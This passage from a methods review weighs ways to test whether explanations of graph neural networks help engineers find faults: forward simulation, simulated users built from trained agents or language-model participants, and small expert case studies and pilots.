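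Forward simulation would favour properties, because a property such as "A node with three incoming links becomes visited" gives the answer for every such node, and the reader only has to count the links. Attributions can also reveal the answer if people see them for the input they are judging. The solution is to show explanations during a practice phase and then test people on new inputs without explanations, much as Teufel and colleagues did when they trained GNNs on explanations.

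Even a fair version of the task has limited value, because someone can predict a faulty model's output perfectly without realising that the model is faulty. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's success at forward simulation did not predict how much the explanations helped them with a real task. The task can still rule out explanations that people cannot understand. If engineers cannot tell from a property what the GNN will do, they are unlikely to find a fault with it.

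#### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participant with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent. They train the agent to give the right answer from the information that a person would see. Its accuracy on new cases shows how much useful information the explanation contains.

One of the researchers' tasks is to detect errors in training data, such as missing values filled in with the average. All explanations of a single model share the same correct answer, so the researchers train many models, some on damaged data and some on clean data. For GNNs, one could train several hundred models, half of them with a shortcut, and compare an agent that sees attributions with one that sees properties.

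Chen and colleagues report that when one explanation helped the agents much more than another, people showed a similar gap. They recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test with people, but not to replace those tests, because agents do not have human biases. Agents also learn from many labelled examples of the fault, while an engineer may be meeting it for the first time. People may therefore overlook information that an agent used successfully. If an agent fails, the explanation probably lacks the information needed, or the agent is too simple to use it.

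Language models can also take the place of participants. They need no special training and can read the same instructions as a person, but they are not reliable substitutes. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) presents a platform for rerunning published experiments with language-model agents, which fail to match human behaviour in specific ways. A later paper on the same platform, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), recommends checking which human patterns the agents reproduce, one hypothesis at a time. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users of a chat agent with people in four countries and finds the simulated users unreliable.

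*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) collects attempts to validate such simulations, some with better results. In one experiment, people led teams of AI agents, and their success correlated strongly (0.81) with their success as leaders of human teams. But agreement on one task does not guarantee it on another. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) states that researchers who make claims about people must establish the agreement rather than assume it. It also notes that the simulated answers depend on the assigned persona, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

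Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran the same experiment with 30 people and with participants simulated by GPT-4o. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgement that kept it from simulating people accurately. In a debugging study, simulated participants would also hide one of the main reasons long lists might fail with people, because a language model can read 89 properties in seconds without getting tired.

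Simulated participants are more useful for testing the trial itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how to check, by reading a language model's reasoning, whether it interprets a study's questions as intended. The organisers of a debugging trial could use this method to discover that an instruction such as "name the cause" is ambiguous, and correct it before taking up real experts' time.

#### Expert case studies

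In a case study, a few experts think aloud while working on realistic models. The organisers learn which explanations the experts open, what they conclude and where they go wrong. A trial that records only whether answers are right would miss mistakes in reasoning like those in the bird study.

A case study without a comparison group cannot show that the explanations caused the successes it reports. Adding conditions does not fully solve the problem if there are few experts. Amarasinghe and colleagues collected 500 decisions in each of seven conditions, but they recruited their analysts from an earlier study that had only three. That many decisions can show precisely how these analysts work, but another three might respond differently to the same explanations.

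A pilot with a few experts can improve a larger trial. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by people an important baseline. In the pilot, an expert who knows the model well could describe its behaviour without naming the fault, and a few colleagues could try to find the fault from that description. If they fail, the fault may be too hard to find in the time allowed, in which case the trial would not be a fair test of either attributions or properties.
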